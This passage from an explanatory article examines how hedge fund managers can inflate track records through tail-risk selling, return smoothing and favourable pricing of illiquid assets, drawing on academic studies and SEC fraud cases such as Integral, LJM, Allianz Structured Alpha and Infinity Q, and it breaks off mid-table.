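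The manager can choose a different target each year, since five identical years might arouse suspicion. Foster and Young's theorem covers any record that matches or beats the benchmark in every period. If a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark's return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, an unskilled manager can produce the same record with a probability of at least 1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T). Excess returns of 6%, 2%, 5%, 3% and 4% are therefore about as easy to copy as five years of 4%. The unskilled manager, whom Foster and Young call the mimic, doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earned those returns. With slightly different options, the mimic can also add the excess returns to those of a stock index instead of a riskless asset.

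The formula gives a minimum because options can cost more than their average payout. If the binary put is worth 3.85 cents under risk-neutral probabilities but has only a 3% chance of paying out, the fund survives 97% of the time. The mimic also avoids the margin calls that ruin many option sellers, because the fund already holds enough cash to pay every claim.

The table shows the minimum probability of copying various records.

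| Annual excess return | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A track record is therefore some evidence of skill, but a modest one is weak evidence. Suppose one manager in ten can reliably earn an excess return of 4% a year, and the other nine are mimics. After five years of meeting that target, the chance that a given survivor is skilled has risen only from 10% to 12%. If the target is 20% a year for twenty years, which few funds achieve, the chance rises to 81%, assuming that the mimics survive no more often than the formula's minimum.

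### Fees, penalties and the manager's own money

Mimicry pays well under ordinary fees. *The Hedge Fund Game* considers a $100 million fund that charges 2% of assets plus 20% of excess returns, when the riskless rate is 5%. A skilled manager who earns an excess return of 10% a year collects more than $80 million over ten years. A mimic who copies that record has expected fees of more than $40 million, despite only a 39% chance of lasting the ten years.

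Investors have tried to discourage this behaviour with better contracts. Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns an incentive fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This stops a manager from charging twice for the same gains after a loss and a recovery. But a mimic's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses, so the high-water mark never reduces the fee.

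Investors could instead withhold the incentive fee until the end of the ten years. If the mimic's fund survives, it will have grown to about $352 million after management fees, compared with $136 million if the manager had held the riskless asset. The incentive fee, 20% of the difference, would be $43 million. Since the fund has a 39% chance of surviving, the expected bonus is about $17 million, on top of the management fees the mimic has already collected. *The Hedge Fund Game* gives the expected bonus as $43 million, but that figure does not account for the 61% chance of a crash.

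A clawback, which requires the manager to repay earlier fees after a loss, works in much the same way. Even if investors can recover all past fees, a mimic who targets 4% a year for five years has an 82% chance of keeping them all. Foster and Young found that, under contracts with clawbacks, mimics could still capture a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled managers.

Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund exposes them to losses in a crash, but it may not deter them from taking hidden tail risk. Fair bets leave the average value of a manager's stake unchanged, and the manager also collects fees from other investors. The manager may also be able to hedge the stake privately.

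Penalties also fail to screen out mimics, because any fee that attracts a skilled manager attracts them too. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 for five years and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can earn 4% a year could turn the $10 into $12.17 by investing it elsewhere, so the fee must be at least $2.17. A mimic has an 18% chance of losing the $10, for an average loss of $1.78, and an 82% chance of earning the fee. The mimic therefore breaks even when the fee is $1.78 divided by 0.82, which is also $2.17. The two break-even fees are equal for a deposit of any size.

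These arguments assume that mimics care only about their average earnings. Most people would hesitate before taking an 18% chance of losing their savings, so large stakes and penalties probably deter some mimics. *The Hedge Fund Game* responds that a cautious mimic could start several funds that appear to be separately managed and have each make independent bets. That would reduce the mimic's risk, but it would take more work and be harder to hide. The theorem supports the claim that contracts can't screen out every mimic more strongly than the claim that they make no difference.

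### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo showed that a very simple strategy could produce a good record. He invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated its returns using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the index and no more than three months to expiry. It started with $10 million and, after setting aside some extra collateral, sold as many puts as the exchange's margin rules allowed.

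| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund lost 32% in August and September 1998, when Russia's default disrupted markets worldwide. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%. An investor might well have taken this as proof that the manager could handle a crisis.

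The simulation starts four years after the crash of October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day. In its first trade, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 while the index was at 387, and collected about $1.1 million. If the index had fallen by 20%, the fund would have owed $11.6 million on those puts, more than its original capital and the premiums combined.

### What disclosure would change

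Investors could have identified this strategy from a list of the fund's positions. They could also have spotted Foster and Young's mimic, whose fund owes its entire value if the index falls below a certain level. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not eliminate gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

Seeing a fund's positions may not be enough to reveal its tail risk. Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, never sells an option. It trades shares to copy the payoff of having sold a put, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. In Lo's example, it holds 5,850 shares of a company when the price is $40.25. A week later the price is $36.50 and the fund holds 33,013 shares, having borrowed the money to buy them. The trades look like bargain hunting, but they reproduce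 the risk of having sold a two-year put with a strike of $25. Lo imagines an investor trying to recognise this pattern in reports on 500 stocks.

The investor therefore also needs to know how the fund would trade if prices fell, or at least what it would lose. Many funds summarise their risk with value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only a small percentage of the time, such as 5%. Lo points out that a value at risk of $10 million may be less informative than knowing that the figure is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by at least 5%, and $1 million otherwise. Managers could provide such conditional estimates without revealing their exact trades, which competitors might copy. However, investors need some way to check the estimates.

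### Integral and the Art Institute

Conrad Seghers co-founded Integral Investment Management, the Texas firm that lost the Art Institute of Chicago's money. According to a newspaper account cited by Goetzmann and colleagues, he boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. They inferred from the same account that the fund had sold out-of-the-money puts. But the court documents are mainly about false valuations, so the case is better evidence about how little investors can learn from reported returns than about put selling.

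In its 2004 *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Seghers overstated the value of Integral's funds by 13% to 77% in most months from June 2000 to September 2001. For the first six of those months, the account that held most of the money was more than 90% in cash and money market funds. Integral's funds then lost more than $20 million between March and September 2001, about half of it on Nasdaq 100 options.

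Integral used what Seghers called an amortization method, which valued a position as if the market would stay at its current level until the position expired. A fund that has sold an out-of-the-money put can use this method to record the premium as a steady profit, even as the put becomes more expensive to buy back. The firm that sent statements to investors used the values Seghers gave it without checking them.

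The Art Institute invested $22.5 million in one of the funds after Seghers falsely told its adviser that errors in the broker's records didn't affect that fund. The museum's statements showed its $43 million in investments beating the stock market when they had fallen by as much as 90%, according to the lawsuit described in Investment Executive's *Chicago museum files suit over alleged fraud*.

A jury found Seghers liable for fraud in 2006 (SEC, 2006), and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Conrad P Seghers* (Jolly, 2008). Seghers had also lost more than $900,000 of his own money, so his personal stake had not protected the other investors.

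### LJM Preservation and Growth

LJM, a Chicago firm, sold mostly out-of-the-money puts on S&P 500 futures and bought some other options as a partial hedge. It opened its Preservation and Growth mutual fund to ordinary savers in 2013. Its sales staff pointed to the strategy's strong performance in the 2008 crash, and the firm's assets grew from about $450 million in early 2016 to $1.3 billion two years later.

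Investors kept asking how much they could lose in a day. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) quotes an email in which LJM's owner, Anthony Caine, told his chief risk officer that the honest answers were ugly and added, "Hell I would run." LJM told investors that the mutual fund's worst-case loss was about 20% and said it had based the figure on past market shocks. According to the SEC, the risk officer had doubled the fund's worst daily loss, about 9%, and rounded up. LJM did run daily tests based on past shocks, and many of them produced estimated losses close to or above 100%.

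The SEC also alleged that LJM increased its risk in late 2017 while promising to keep it steady. Volatility was low, so options brought in less premium, and LJM sold more puts with strikes closer to the market to meet its return targets. In one internal report, LJM estimated how much the mutual fund would lose if the S&P 500 fell by 5% and implied volatility rose by half. That estimate increased from 18.6% at the start of October to 61.4% at the end of January.

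In January 2018, the risk officer recommended closing positions, but Caine refused because that would have locked in a loss for the quarter. In an email that month, he had told his co-manager to keep a route back to the high-water mark. A high-water mark can give a manager who is slightly below the previous peak a reason to take more risk, and the theorem does not cover this danger.

On February 2 and 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell a total of just over 6%. LJM's funds lost about 80% of their value, or more than $1 billion. Their good record in 2008 had come from different positions, so it was little help in predicting their 2018 losses.

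Caine denied the charges. SWFI's *Remember Volmageddon?* reported him as saying that LJM had fully disclosed the risk of loss and had not departed from its usual practices. He, his co-manager and the two LJM companies agreed to the judgments that ended the case in June 2025, without admitting or denying the allegations. The amounts the SEC (2025) lists total about $6 million, including interest and penalties. The court also barred Caine for three years from managing anyone else's investments except those of his wife and children.

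### Allianz Structured Alpha

Large institutions can fall for the same kind of strategy. Structured Alpha was a group of funds run by the American investment arm of the German insurer Allianz. Its managers sold puts and calls to collect premiums and were supposed to buy other options as protection against a crash. FX News Group's *Allianz Global Investors to pay over $1 billion to resolve SEC charges* reports about $11 billion invested and more than $550 million in fees.

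According to The Wealth Advisor, five of the funds lost between 49% and 97% in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. In May 2022, the Allianz subsidiary pleaded guilty and admitted that it had misled investors about the risks since 2014. The managers had not bought the promised hedges and had altered numerous reports to hide losses and make the risk look smaller, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2022).

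So even an investor who had asked Structured Alpha for stress tests as well as returns could have received false reassurance. Disclosure is much more useful when a broker or independent administrator supplies the positions directly and someone other than the manager calculates the possible losses.

The managers had a lot to gain from the funds' apparent success. The two most senior each received almost $50 million in bonuses over five years, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Desperately Seeking Alpha (and Getting Caught)*.

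### Deliberate gaming and honest misjudgement

All three cases involved allegations of deception, but a fund can have hidden tail risk without anyone lying. A manager who has sold puts for five years without a crash has seen the same good results as the investors, and may believe that they reflect skill. *The Hedge Fund Game* distinguishes con artists from traders who mistake their luck for skill, but the outcome for investors is essentially the same.

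Returns alone can't show whether a manager deliberately deceived investors, since even a large loss shows only that the strategy was risky. Courts therefore look for evidence of what the manager knew. In July 2001, Seghers reported "respectable returns", and three weeks later he told his lawyer that the funds were "in the toilet", according to Courthouse News. In LJM's case, the strongest evidence of deliberate deception is the gap between the 20% estimate and the firm's own stress tests, although Caine testified that he never saw those tests while managing the funds.

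Selling tail risk can also be a legitimate business. Lo gives the example of catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies against events such as hurricanes. These reinsurers study the probability and size of possible losses and set aside capital to pay for them.

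## Return smoothing and the volatility it hides

Unlike selling tail risk, which changes what a fund earns, smoothing changes only when the fund reports its gains and losses. A fund's true return is the change in the price its portfolio would sell for, and its reported return is the change the manager announces. If each reported return averages this month's true return with those of earlier months, good and bad months partly cancel out and measured volatility falls.

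Smoothing can happen without dishonesty, because the only prices for assets that rarely trade may be old ones or brokers' estimates that lag the market. Researchers can measure fairly well how much volatility smoothing hides, but they have had much more trouble showing how much of the smoothing is deliberate.

### The smoothing model

The standard model comes from Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, which appeared in a journal the following year. In the version they applied to real funds, the reported return is a weighted average of three months' true returns:

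reported return = θ₀ × this month's true return + θ₁ × last month's + θ₂ × the month before that

The weights add up to one, so every gain or loss eventually appears in full in the reported returns. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a fund that loses 10% in March and returns zero in April and May reports losses of 5% in March, 3% in April and 2% in May.

Because the weights sum to one, the mean reported return equals the mean true return, but the variances differ. Multiplying a return by θ multiplies its variance by θ², and the variances of independent returns add, so the reported variance is the true variance times θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂². In the example, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The reported standard deviation is therefore √0.38, or 0.616, times the true one, and the reported Sharpe ratio is 1/0.616, or 1.62, times its true value. A fund with a true mean excess return of 1% a month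 and a true monthly volatility of 4% has a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25, but it reports a volatility of 2.5% and a ratio of 0.41.

The table compares this example with other sets of weights, most of them from Getmansky and colleagues.

| Weights, starting with the current month | Reported Sharpe ratio, as a multiple of the true one | Measured beta, as a share of the true one | Correlation between consecutive months |
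|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 1.27 | 76% | 25% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.62 | 50% | 55% |
| One-third for each of three months | 1.73 | 33% | 67% |
| One-sixth for each of six months | 2.45 | 17% | 83% |

### Serial correlation and lagged beta

Smoothing tends to make consecutive reported returns move together, because April's reported return, for example, contains part of March's true return. Investors can look for this pattern, known as serial correlation. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2)/0.38, or 0.55, between consecutive months and 0.26 between months two apart.

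Smoothing also lowers measured beta, which raises measured alpha. Suppose a fund has a true beta of 0.8 and earns 4.8% a year above the riskless rate, while the stock market's mean excess return is 6% a year. The fund's true alpha is zero. If only half of its response to the market appears in the same month's reported return, its measured beta is 0.4 and its measured alpha is 4.8% − 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4% a year.

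The remedy is to also estimate how the fund responds to the market's returns in earlier months. In the example, the three coefficients are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to the true beta of 0.8, and the alpha disappears. *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry* (Bollen and Krepely, 2006) describes a 2001 study by Asness, Krail and Liew in which including the market's past returns fully explained the abnormal returns of hedge fund indices.

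### Longer periods and Lo's correction

Measuring returns over longer periods undoes much of the effect, because most of each delayed gain or loss arrives within the same period. Over a year, only the returns near the beginning and end fall in the wrong period. For the same weights, smoothing inflates a Sharpe ratio by 62% with monthly returns, 17% with quarterly returns and less than 4% with annual returns. The drawback is a smaller sample, since a five-year record contains only five annual returns, compared with sixty monthly ones.

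Lo's 2002 article on the statistics of Sharpe ratios offers a way to keep the monthly data. Instead of multiplying the monthly ratio by √12, the investor uses a factor that depends on the serial correlations. If ρ₁ is the correlation between consecutive months, ρ₂ the correlation between months two apart, and so on, then:

annual ratio = monthly ratio × 12/√(12 + 2(11ρ₁ + 10ρ₂ + … + ρ₁₁))

When all the correlations are zero, the factor is 12/√12, which is √12 again. Positive correlations make it smaller. For the fund above, the factor falls from 3.46 to 2.21, which lowers the annual ratio from 1.40 to 0.90, close to the true value of 0.87.

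The investor has to estimate the correlations from the fund's record. Even five years, a long record for a hedge fund, is short for estimating them, so Getmansky and colleagues derived a small-sample version of the correction.

### Smoothing in 908 hedge funds

Getmansky and colleagues estimated the weights for 908 funds that reported at least five years of monthly returns between 1977 and 2001. The table shows averages for the main styles. The Sharpe ratios are calculated without subtracting the riskless return.

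| Style | Funds | Correlation between consecutive months | Weight on the current month | Annual Sharpe ratio, √12 rule | Annual Sharpe ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed income | 13 | 22% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| Convertible bonds | 15 | 23% | 0.84 | 1.83 | 1.55 |
| Event driven (takeovers, bankruptcies) | 109 | 21% | 0.81 | 2.36 | 2.08 |
| Relative value | 85 | 18% | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.89 |
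| Emerging markets | 72 | 19% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Funds of funds | 132 | 18% | 0.85 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| US equity | 162 | 8% | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Managed futures | 93 | 0% | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| All funds | 908 | 12% | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

The pattern fits illiquidity well. Futures and large US stocks trade constantly, and funds that hold them show little or no smoothing. (A weight above one means returns tend to reverse slightly.) Funds that hold bonds, distressed companies or emerging-market assets show much more smoothing.

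Smoothing inflated the Sharpe ratio by only about a tenth for the average fund, but by far more in the worst cases. The fund with the lowest weight on the current month had estimated weights of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, which multiply the ratio by 1.63, almost the same as in the worked example. Lo told Lux that some funds' returns were "almost a straight line".

Serial correlation can have causes other than smoothing, and Getmansky and colleagues tested several. One is that the manager has failed to exploit a predictable pattern, but a manager who knew that good months followed good months could profit by taking bigger positions after them, which would remove the pattern. Another is that the fund's expected return changes over time. Even when they let the expected return jump between two levels five percentage points a month apart, the correlation never exceeded 15% at realistic volatility. Changes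 in leverage produced correlations of about 1% at most in their simulations, and incentive fees produced small negative ones. None of these causes could account for the correlations of 30% to 50% in some funds' returns.

Illiquid holdings can produce such figures even if the manager does nothing to smooth returns. The same model gave a weight of only 0.67 for the American Express Extra Income Fund, a mutual fund that held low-rated corporate bonds and whose returns had a serial correlation of 35%. Mutual funds face much stricter disclosure rules than hedge funds, so deliberate smoothing is a less likely explanation there. A hedge fund with similar figures may just own similar bonds.

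### Do managers delay losses?

Stale prices delay the reporting of both gains and losses. A manager who smooths on purpose has more reason to delay losses, because losses drive investors away. Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, built a test on this difference. They assumed that the manager reports gains at once and spreads losses over later months. The report that follows a bad month then includes part of that month's loss, while the report that follows a good month includes no delayed gain. A sign of deliberate smoothing is therefore serial correlation that is stronger after bad months than after good ones.

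In 2004, National Australia Bank announced losses of A$360 million on currency options, which its traders had hidden with false entries. According to the 2006 draft by Bollen and Krepely, the traders reported profits in five months when they had actually lost money. They also under-reported some profits, but only to offset earlier overstatements. In October 2002, for example, they made A$8.9 million but reported less than A$1 million, because they had started the month with A$7.8 million of invented gains. Bollen and Krepely also review 53 hedge fund fraud cases brought by the SEC. At least 34 involved misstated returns, and in its releases on those cases the SEC never mentions a fund that undervalued its assets.

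The test misses many funds that delay losses. In simulations, it detected 80% of them when given ten years of returns and the market risks the fund was taking, but only 33% when given three years. It flagged only 5% of real hedge funds, although almost 40% of distressed-debt and emerging-market funds had significant ordinary serial correlation. If the test used the conventional 5% significance level, it would flag about 5% of honest funds by chance.

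Two further results suggest that the flags are not all due to chance. Bollen and Pool found that the pattern was more likely in funds with large and volatile investor flows, whose managers had the most to fear from withdrawals, and that it tended to precede fraud charges. Neither result shows that a particular flagged fund is dishonest, and the 2006 draft recommends the test only for choosing funds to inspect more closely.

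Asness and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Their hedge fund index had a coefficient of 0.79 on previous falls in the S&P 500 but only 0.17 on previous rises, as if funds reported losses more slowly than gains. But the index's total beta was also much higher in falling markets (1.38) than in rising ones (0.44). Funds that have sold options respond more to falls than to rises even without reporting delays, so delayed losses may not be the whole explanation.

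### The gap at zero

A manager can also hide a small loss, for example by reporting a return of −0.2% as +0.1%. This hardly changes the Sharpe ratio, but it reduces the number of losing months, which investors notice. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, looked for this practice by combining the monthly returns of many funds into one distribution. According to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008), they used more than 215,000 returns from 1994 to 2005. If nobody rounds losses up, the number of returns should change smoothly across zero. They found far more small gains than small losses.

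Two details suggested misreporting. The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit, when a false valuation would be hardest to defend. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool added up returns over two months, as it would if managers had to reverse their invented gains soon afterwards. They estimated that misreporting affected more than 20,000 returns, nearly one in ten.

Jorion and Schwarz (2014), in *Are hedge fund managers systematically misreporting?*, replied that ordinary fee accounting can create the gap. Hedge funds report returns after incentive fees, which apply only to gains. If a fund at its high-water mark charges 20%, it reports a 1.25% gain before fees as 1%, but reports a 1% loss unchanged. Fees compress gains between 0% and 1.25% into the range from 0% to 1%, so reported returns are 25% denser just above zero than just below it, even if the fund values every asset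 honestly. The effect is smaller for a fund that has already set aside fees that year, because a loss reduces those fees.

The data support this explanation for funds that hold liquid assets. Funds without incentive fees had no gap until Jorion and Schwarz subtracted hypothetical fees from their returns. Funds that buy and short shares had a gap after fees but none before. In less liquid styles, a smaller gap remained before fees. Jorion and Schwarz attribute it mainly to the assets themselves, partly because bond yields could not fall below zero. They also found a large gap in mutual funds that hold assets other than shares, where they say managers cannot manipulate prices.

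Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, found another innocent cause. Australian pension funds must tell their regulator how much of each return came from income, such as dividends and interest, and how much from changes in asset prices. Using 12,412 quarterly returns, Chan found a gap in total returns but none in price changes, which are the only part a manager could inflate through false valuations. Dividends were higher relative to share prices when those prices had fallen, so they lifted many funds' returns from just below zero to just above it. The same gap appears in the returns of listed US shares, which come straight from market prices.

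Chan's result makes the gap weaker evidence of mispricing, but it does not rule out mispricing by hedge funds. The pension funds held mostly listed shares and bonds, which their managers had little scope to misprice. Dividends also explain less of the gap in hedge funds that own few shares.

The gap disappears before audits, and this is the hardest finding to explain innocently. Fee accounting might explain part of it. Many audits cover the calendar year, and by autumn a successful fund has usually set aside fees that would absorb part of any loss, which makes the gap smaller. Dividends don't obviously explain why the gap would change before an audit.

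*The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2013) provides more direct evidence by comparing the values that hedge fund advisers reported for their shares with public closing prices. About 7% of the positions did not match, and advisers with more mismatches had a larger gap at zero. The mismatches also grew after an adviser began reporting to a commercial database, where potential investors could see the returns. Fees and dividends would not explain that timing.

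### The December effect

Hedge funds usually collect incentive fees once a year, so managers have the strongest reason to report a good return in December. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik (2009), in *Do hedge funds manage their reported returns?*, examined 11,305 funds from 1994 to 2006. Before fees, December returns were 1.26 percentage points higher than the average for the other eleven months. Much of the difference arose because markets also did well in December. Adjusting for this still left 0.44 points unexplained, which is large compared with the average monthly return of 1.15%.

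The extra return was larger in funds whose managers had more to gain or more room for discretion.

| Comparison | Extra December return, first group | Extra December return, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the level that earns an incentive fee, or well below it | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| High or low volatility | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Illiquid or liquid assets | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Investors can withdraw quickly or slowly | 0.59 | 0.33 |

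Two comparisons showed no significant difference, one between funds with short and long initial lock-up periods and the other between the year's best and worst performers. Mutual funds pushing up share prices at year-end could explain at most 0.03 points of the raw December difference.

Agarwal and colleagues considered two ways a manager could produce the extra December return. The manager could save, by under-reporting gains earlier in the year to keep a reserve against bad months, then reporting whatever remained in December, when the auditors arrive. Or the manager could borrow from January, for instance by buying more of the fund's own holdings on the last day of the year to push up their prices. The researchers found strong evidence of saving but only weak evidence of borrowing.

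Saving is smoothing in the sense of the model, and it raises the Sharpe ratio for most of the year. It also attracts money, since investors put more into funds that reported more positive months, even when other characteristics were the same. But saving is almost the opposite of the behaviour that Bollen and Pool tested for, in which managers report gains at once and delay losses. The two can coexist, since managers have to overstate returns when they have no reserve to draw on, but their difference is a reason not to treat all the studies as evidence of a single practice.

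Honest funds could also produce some of the December pattern if their valuations lagged the market all year and an annual audit brought them up to date. Funds whose assets had risen would then report an extra gain in December, and those whose assets had fallen would report an extra loss. This matches the largest difference in the table. It is harder to see why such lags would depend on how quickly investors can withdraw.

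### Separating illiquidity from intent

Serial correlation alone doesn't show whether a manager smoothed deliberately, because old prices and deliberate delays can lead to identical reports. One approach is to compare a fund with others that hold similar assets. Getmansky and colleagues did this for ten funds that traded convertible bonds. For one fund, the estimated weight on the current month rose from 0.65 to 0.96 once they took account of an index of similar funds, so its smoothing looked typical of the market. For another, the weight stayed at about 0.53. The second fund deserves more scrutiny, but it may have owned less liquid bonds than the funds in the index. If most managers in the index smooth their returns, a dishonest manager's fund will look normal.

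Information about how a fund operates is better evidence of intent than serial correlation is. *Hedge Funds*, a study of pricing controls and smoothing, used data on who priced each fund's assets and how. It linked smoothing to prices that outsiders could not easily verify and to managers with more discretion over those prices. However, the assets that are hardest to verify also tend to be the least liquid, so illiquidity may explain part of this link.

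Changes in the law provide another test because they can affect managers' behaviour without changing their assets. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, studied three changes that alternately tightened and relaxed US disclosure rules, and found that regulation reduced misreporting. Her measures included the gap at zero and December returns. The legal changes would have had little effect on fee accounting or dividends, so managers' choices probably caused part of both patterns.

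Together, these studies make it likely that some managers smooth returns deliberately, but they do not reliably estimate how many. An investor who only wants to compare Sharpe ratios does not need to know this, since honest and dishonest smoothing inflate the ratio equally.

### Recovering the true returns

If the weights are known, an investor can reverse the smoothing month by month:

true return = (reported return − θ₁ × last month's true return − θ₂ × the true return before that)/θ₀

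In the first example, the fund reported −5% in March after two months with true returns of zero, so its true March return was −5%/0.5, or −10%. For April, the formula gives (−3% + 0.3 × 10%)/0.5, which equals the true return of zero.

Smoothing also hides tail risk, so unsmoothed returns matter for more than the Sharpe ratio. In the example, the worst month looks half as bad as it was. Averaging also brings the distribution of returns closer to a bell curve, so with these weights a true skewness of −2 appears as about −1.4. A fund that sells crash insurance on illiquid assets can therefore look safer in its reports than it is, even after a crash.

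Later work has extended the model. *Risk Measures for Autocorrelated Hedge Fund Returns* (Di Cesare, Stork and de Vries, 2015) derived adjusted measures of downside risk and of a fund's exposure to system-wide financial crises, including for returns with fat tails. *Risk Measurement Illiquidity Distortions* (Chen, Tindall and Wu, 2012, revised 2018), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, let volatility change over time and allowed for skewed returns. It found that this described hedge funds better than the original three-month average alone.

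All these methods depend on weights estimated from the fund's own reports. If a manager delays losses but not gains, no single set of weights fits, and the unsmoothed record will still understate the worst months. A loss the manager has not begun to report will not appear in it at all.

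## Illiquid assets and the choice of their reported prices

A manager who holds listed shares can rarely hide a loss, because anyone can look up the price. But for a private company, a private loan or a custom derivative, the fund's accounts use an estimated price, called a mark, and whoever chooses it also determines the reported return for the period. Smoothing leaves the average return unchanged, but an inflated mark can both raise the average and lower the volatility, and the error can last until the fund sells the asset.

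### How an untraded asset gets a mark

US accounting rules define fair value as the price at which a fund could sell an asset in an orderly transaction on the reporting date. They sort marks into three levels by the evidence used to set them. A Level 1 mark is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as the closing price of a listed share. A Level 2 mark relies on other observable data, such as the price of a similar bond. A Level 3 mark depends on important inputs that outsiders cannot observe, such as a forecast of a private company's profits.

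For assets below Level 1, a manager can ask dealers for quotes, run a valuation model or hire an appraiser. A fund that owns stakes in other funds usually copies their reported net asset value (NAV), which is the value of their assets minus their debts. These figures are old when they arrive, because private equity firms report 45 to 90 days after the end of a quarter, according to Institutional Investor's *Everyone Wants to Know What Private Assets Are Really Worth*.

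The usual way to value a private company is to compare it with listed ones. Suppose a private equity fund owns a company with annual profits of $50 million and debt of $300 million. If the shares and debt of similar listed companies are together worth ten times annual profits, the whole company is worth $500 million and the fund's equity is worth $200 million. Honest owners can still arrive at different values. For instance, Institutional Investor notes that a firm with a controlling stake may add a premium for control.

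### Favourable inputs, stale marks and friendly quotes

Because of the debt, small choices have large effects on the value of the equity. If the manager picks a group of listed companies worth eleven times their profits, the private company is worth $550 million and the equity rises 25% to $250 million. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, also point to the manager's choice of growth and discount rates in cash-flow models and of when to write off a failed investment.

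A manager can use the same discretion to hide a fall in the market. If the valuations of the listed companies drop from ten times profits to eight, the equity is worth $100 million, half its previous value. If the manager instead uses an average multiple over the past two years, say 9.5, the reported value is $175 million and the reported loss is 12.5%. If the market recovers within a year, investors never see the rest of the loss.

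Managers can also influence prices that are based on dealer quotes. If three dealers value a bond at 90, 94 and 98, the average is 94, but a manager who finds a reason to discard the lowest quote can report 96. A dealer who wants the fund's business and does not expect to have to trade at the quoted price has little reason to object if the manager suggests a figure.

*Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, a study of US buyout and venture capital investments, found that past marks help predict later performance. Companies whose marks had been stale, or whose managers had marked them down often, tended to do worse later, and investments with larger interim marks had lower future returns. If marks were the best available estimates, their history would not help predict returns. The findings are therefore evidence that marks lag or overshoot, though they do not show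 that managers intended either.

### Day-one gains on discounted purchases

Secondaries funds buy stakes in private equity funds from investors who want to leave early, often for less than the reported NAV. If a secondaries fund pays $80 for a stake with a NAV of $100, accounting rules generally let it carry the stake at NAV and so report a 25% gain on the day of purchase.

A steady series of gains raises the Sharpe ratio, but a single large gain may not. If a $100 million fund spends $4 million every month on stakes with a NAV of $5 million, a 20% discount, it reports a monthly gain of $1 million, or 1%, with almost no volatility. These gains stop when the fund stops buying, so it needs a constant supply of cash, and it must buy more as it grows to earn the same percentage.

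*University endowments overvaluing PE portfolios*, by the valuation firm Stout, argues that a low sale price does not prove that the NAV was too high, because sellers often have undisclosed reasons for leaving early. That is a fair point about the stake's value to someone who can hold it for years. It is a weaker defence of the day-one gain, because fair value means what the fund could sell the stake for now, and the seller has just accepted $80. The distinction matters most in funds that let investors join at NAV, since an investor who joins the next day pays $100 for the same stake.

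### Moving a closing price

Managers can even influence a Level 1 mark. Suppose a fund owns a million shares of a small company at $10. In the last minutes of the quarter, the manager buys another 10,000 and pushes the closing price up to $10.20. The fund overpays by at most $2,000, but its existing shares gain $200,000 on paper. The price usually falls back soon, so the next quarter begins with a loss. The trade moves returns from the next quarter into the current one, and a manager who uses it only at the end of bad quarters lowers the fund's measured volatility.

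*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) found that US mutual funds inflated quarter-end prices by buying more of the shares they already held. It estimated the inflation at about 0.5% a year for large-company funds and well over 2% for small-company funds. *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2013) found that stocks in the top quartile of hedge fund ownership had an abnormal return of 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25% the next day.

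Both studies found that much of the rise came in the final minutes of trading, and that it was stronger where managers had more to gain from a better result. Deliberate trading is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the effect, though other buying at quarter end could explain some of it. The effect is small compared with how much a manager can change the reported price of an asset that has no closing price.

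### Infinity Q

James Velissaris founded Infinity Q, a New York firm that ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund. Both held many variance swaps, private contracts that pay the buyer if an index fluctuates more than an agreed amount between two dates. A corridor variance swap counts only the days when the index is within a set range, so a wider range makes the swap more valuable to the buyer.

Infinity Q told investors that an independent service run by Bloomberg priced these contracts. The SEC alleged in its complaint that from at least February 2017 Velissaris controlled the prices by altering the models and their inputs.

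| What Velissaris changed | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
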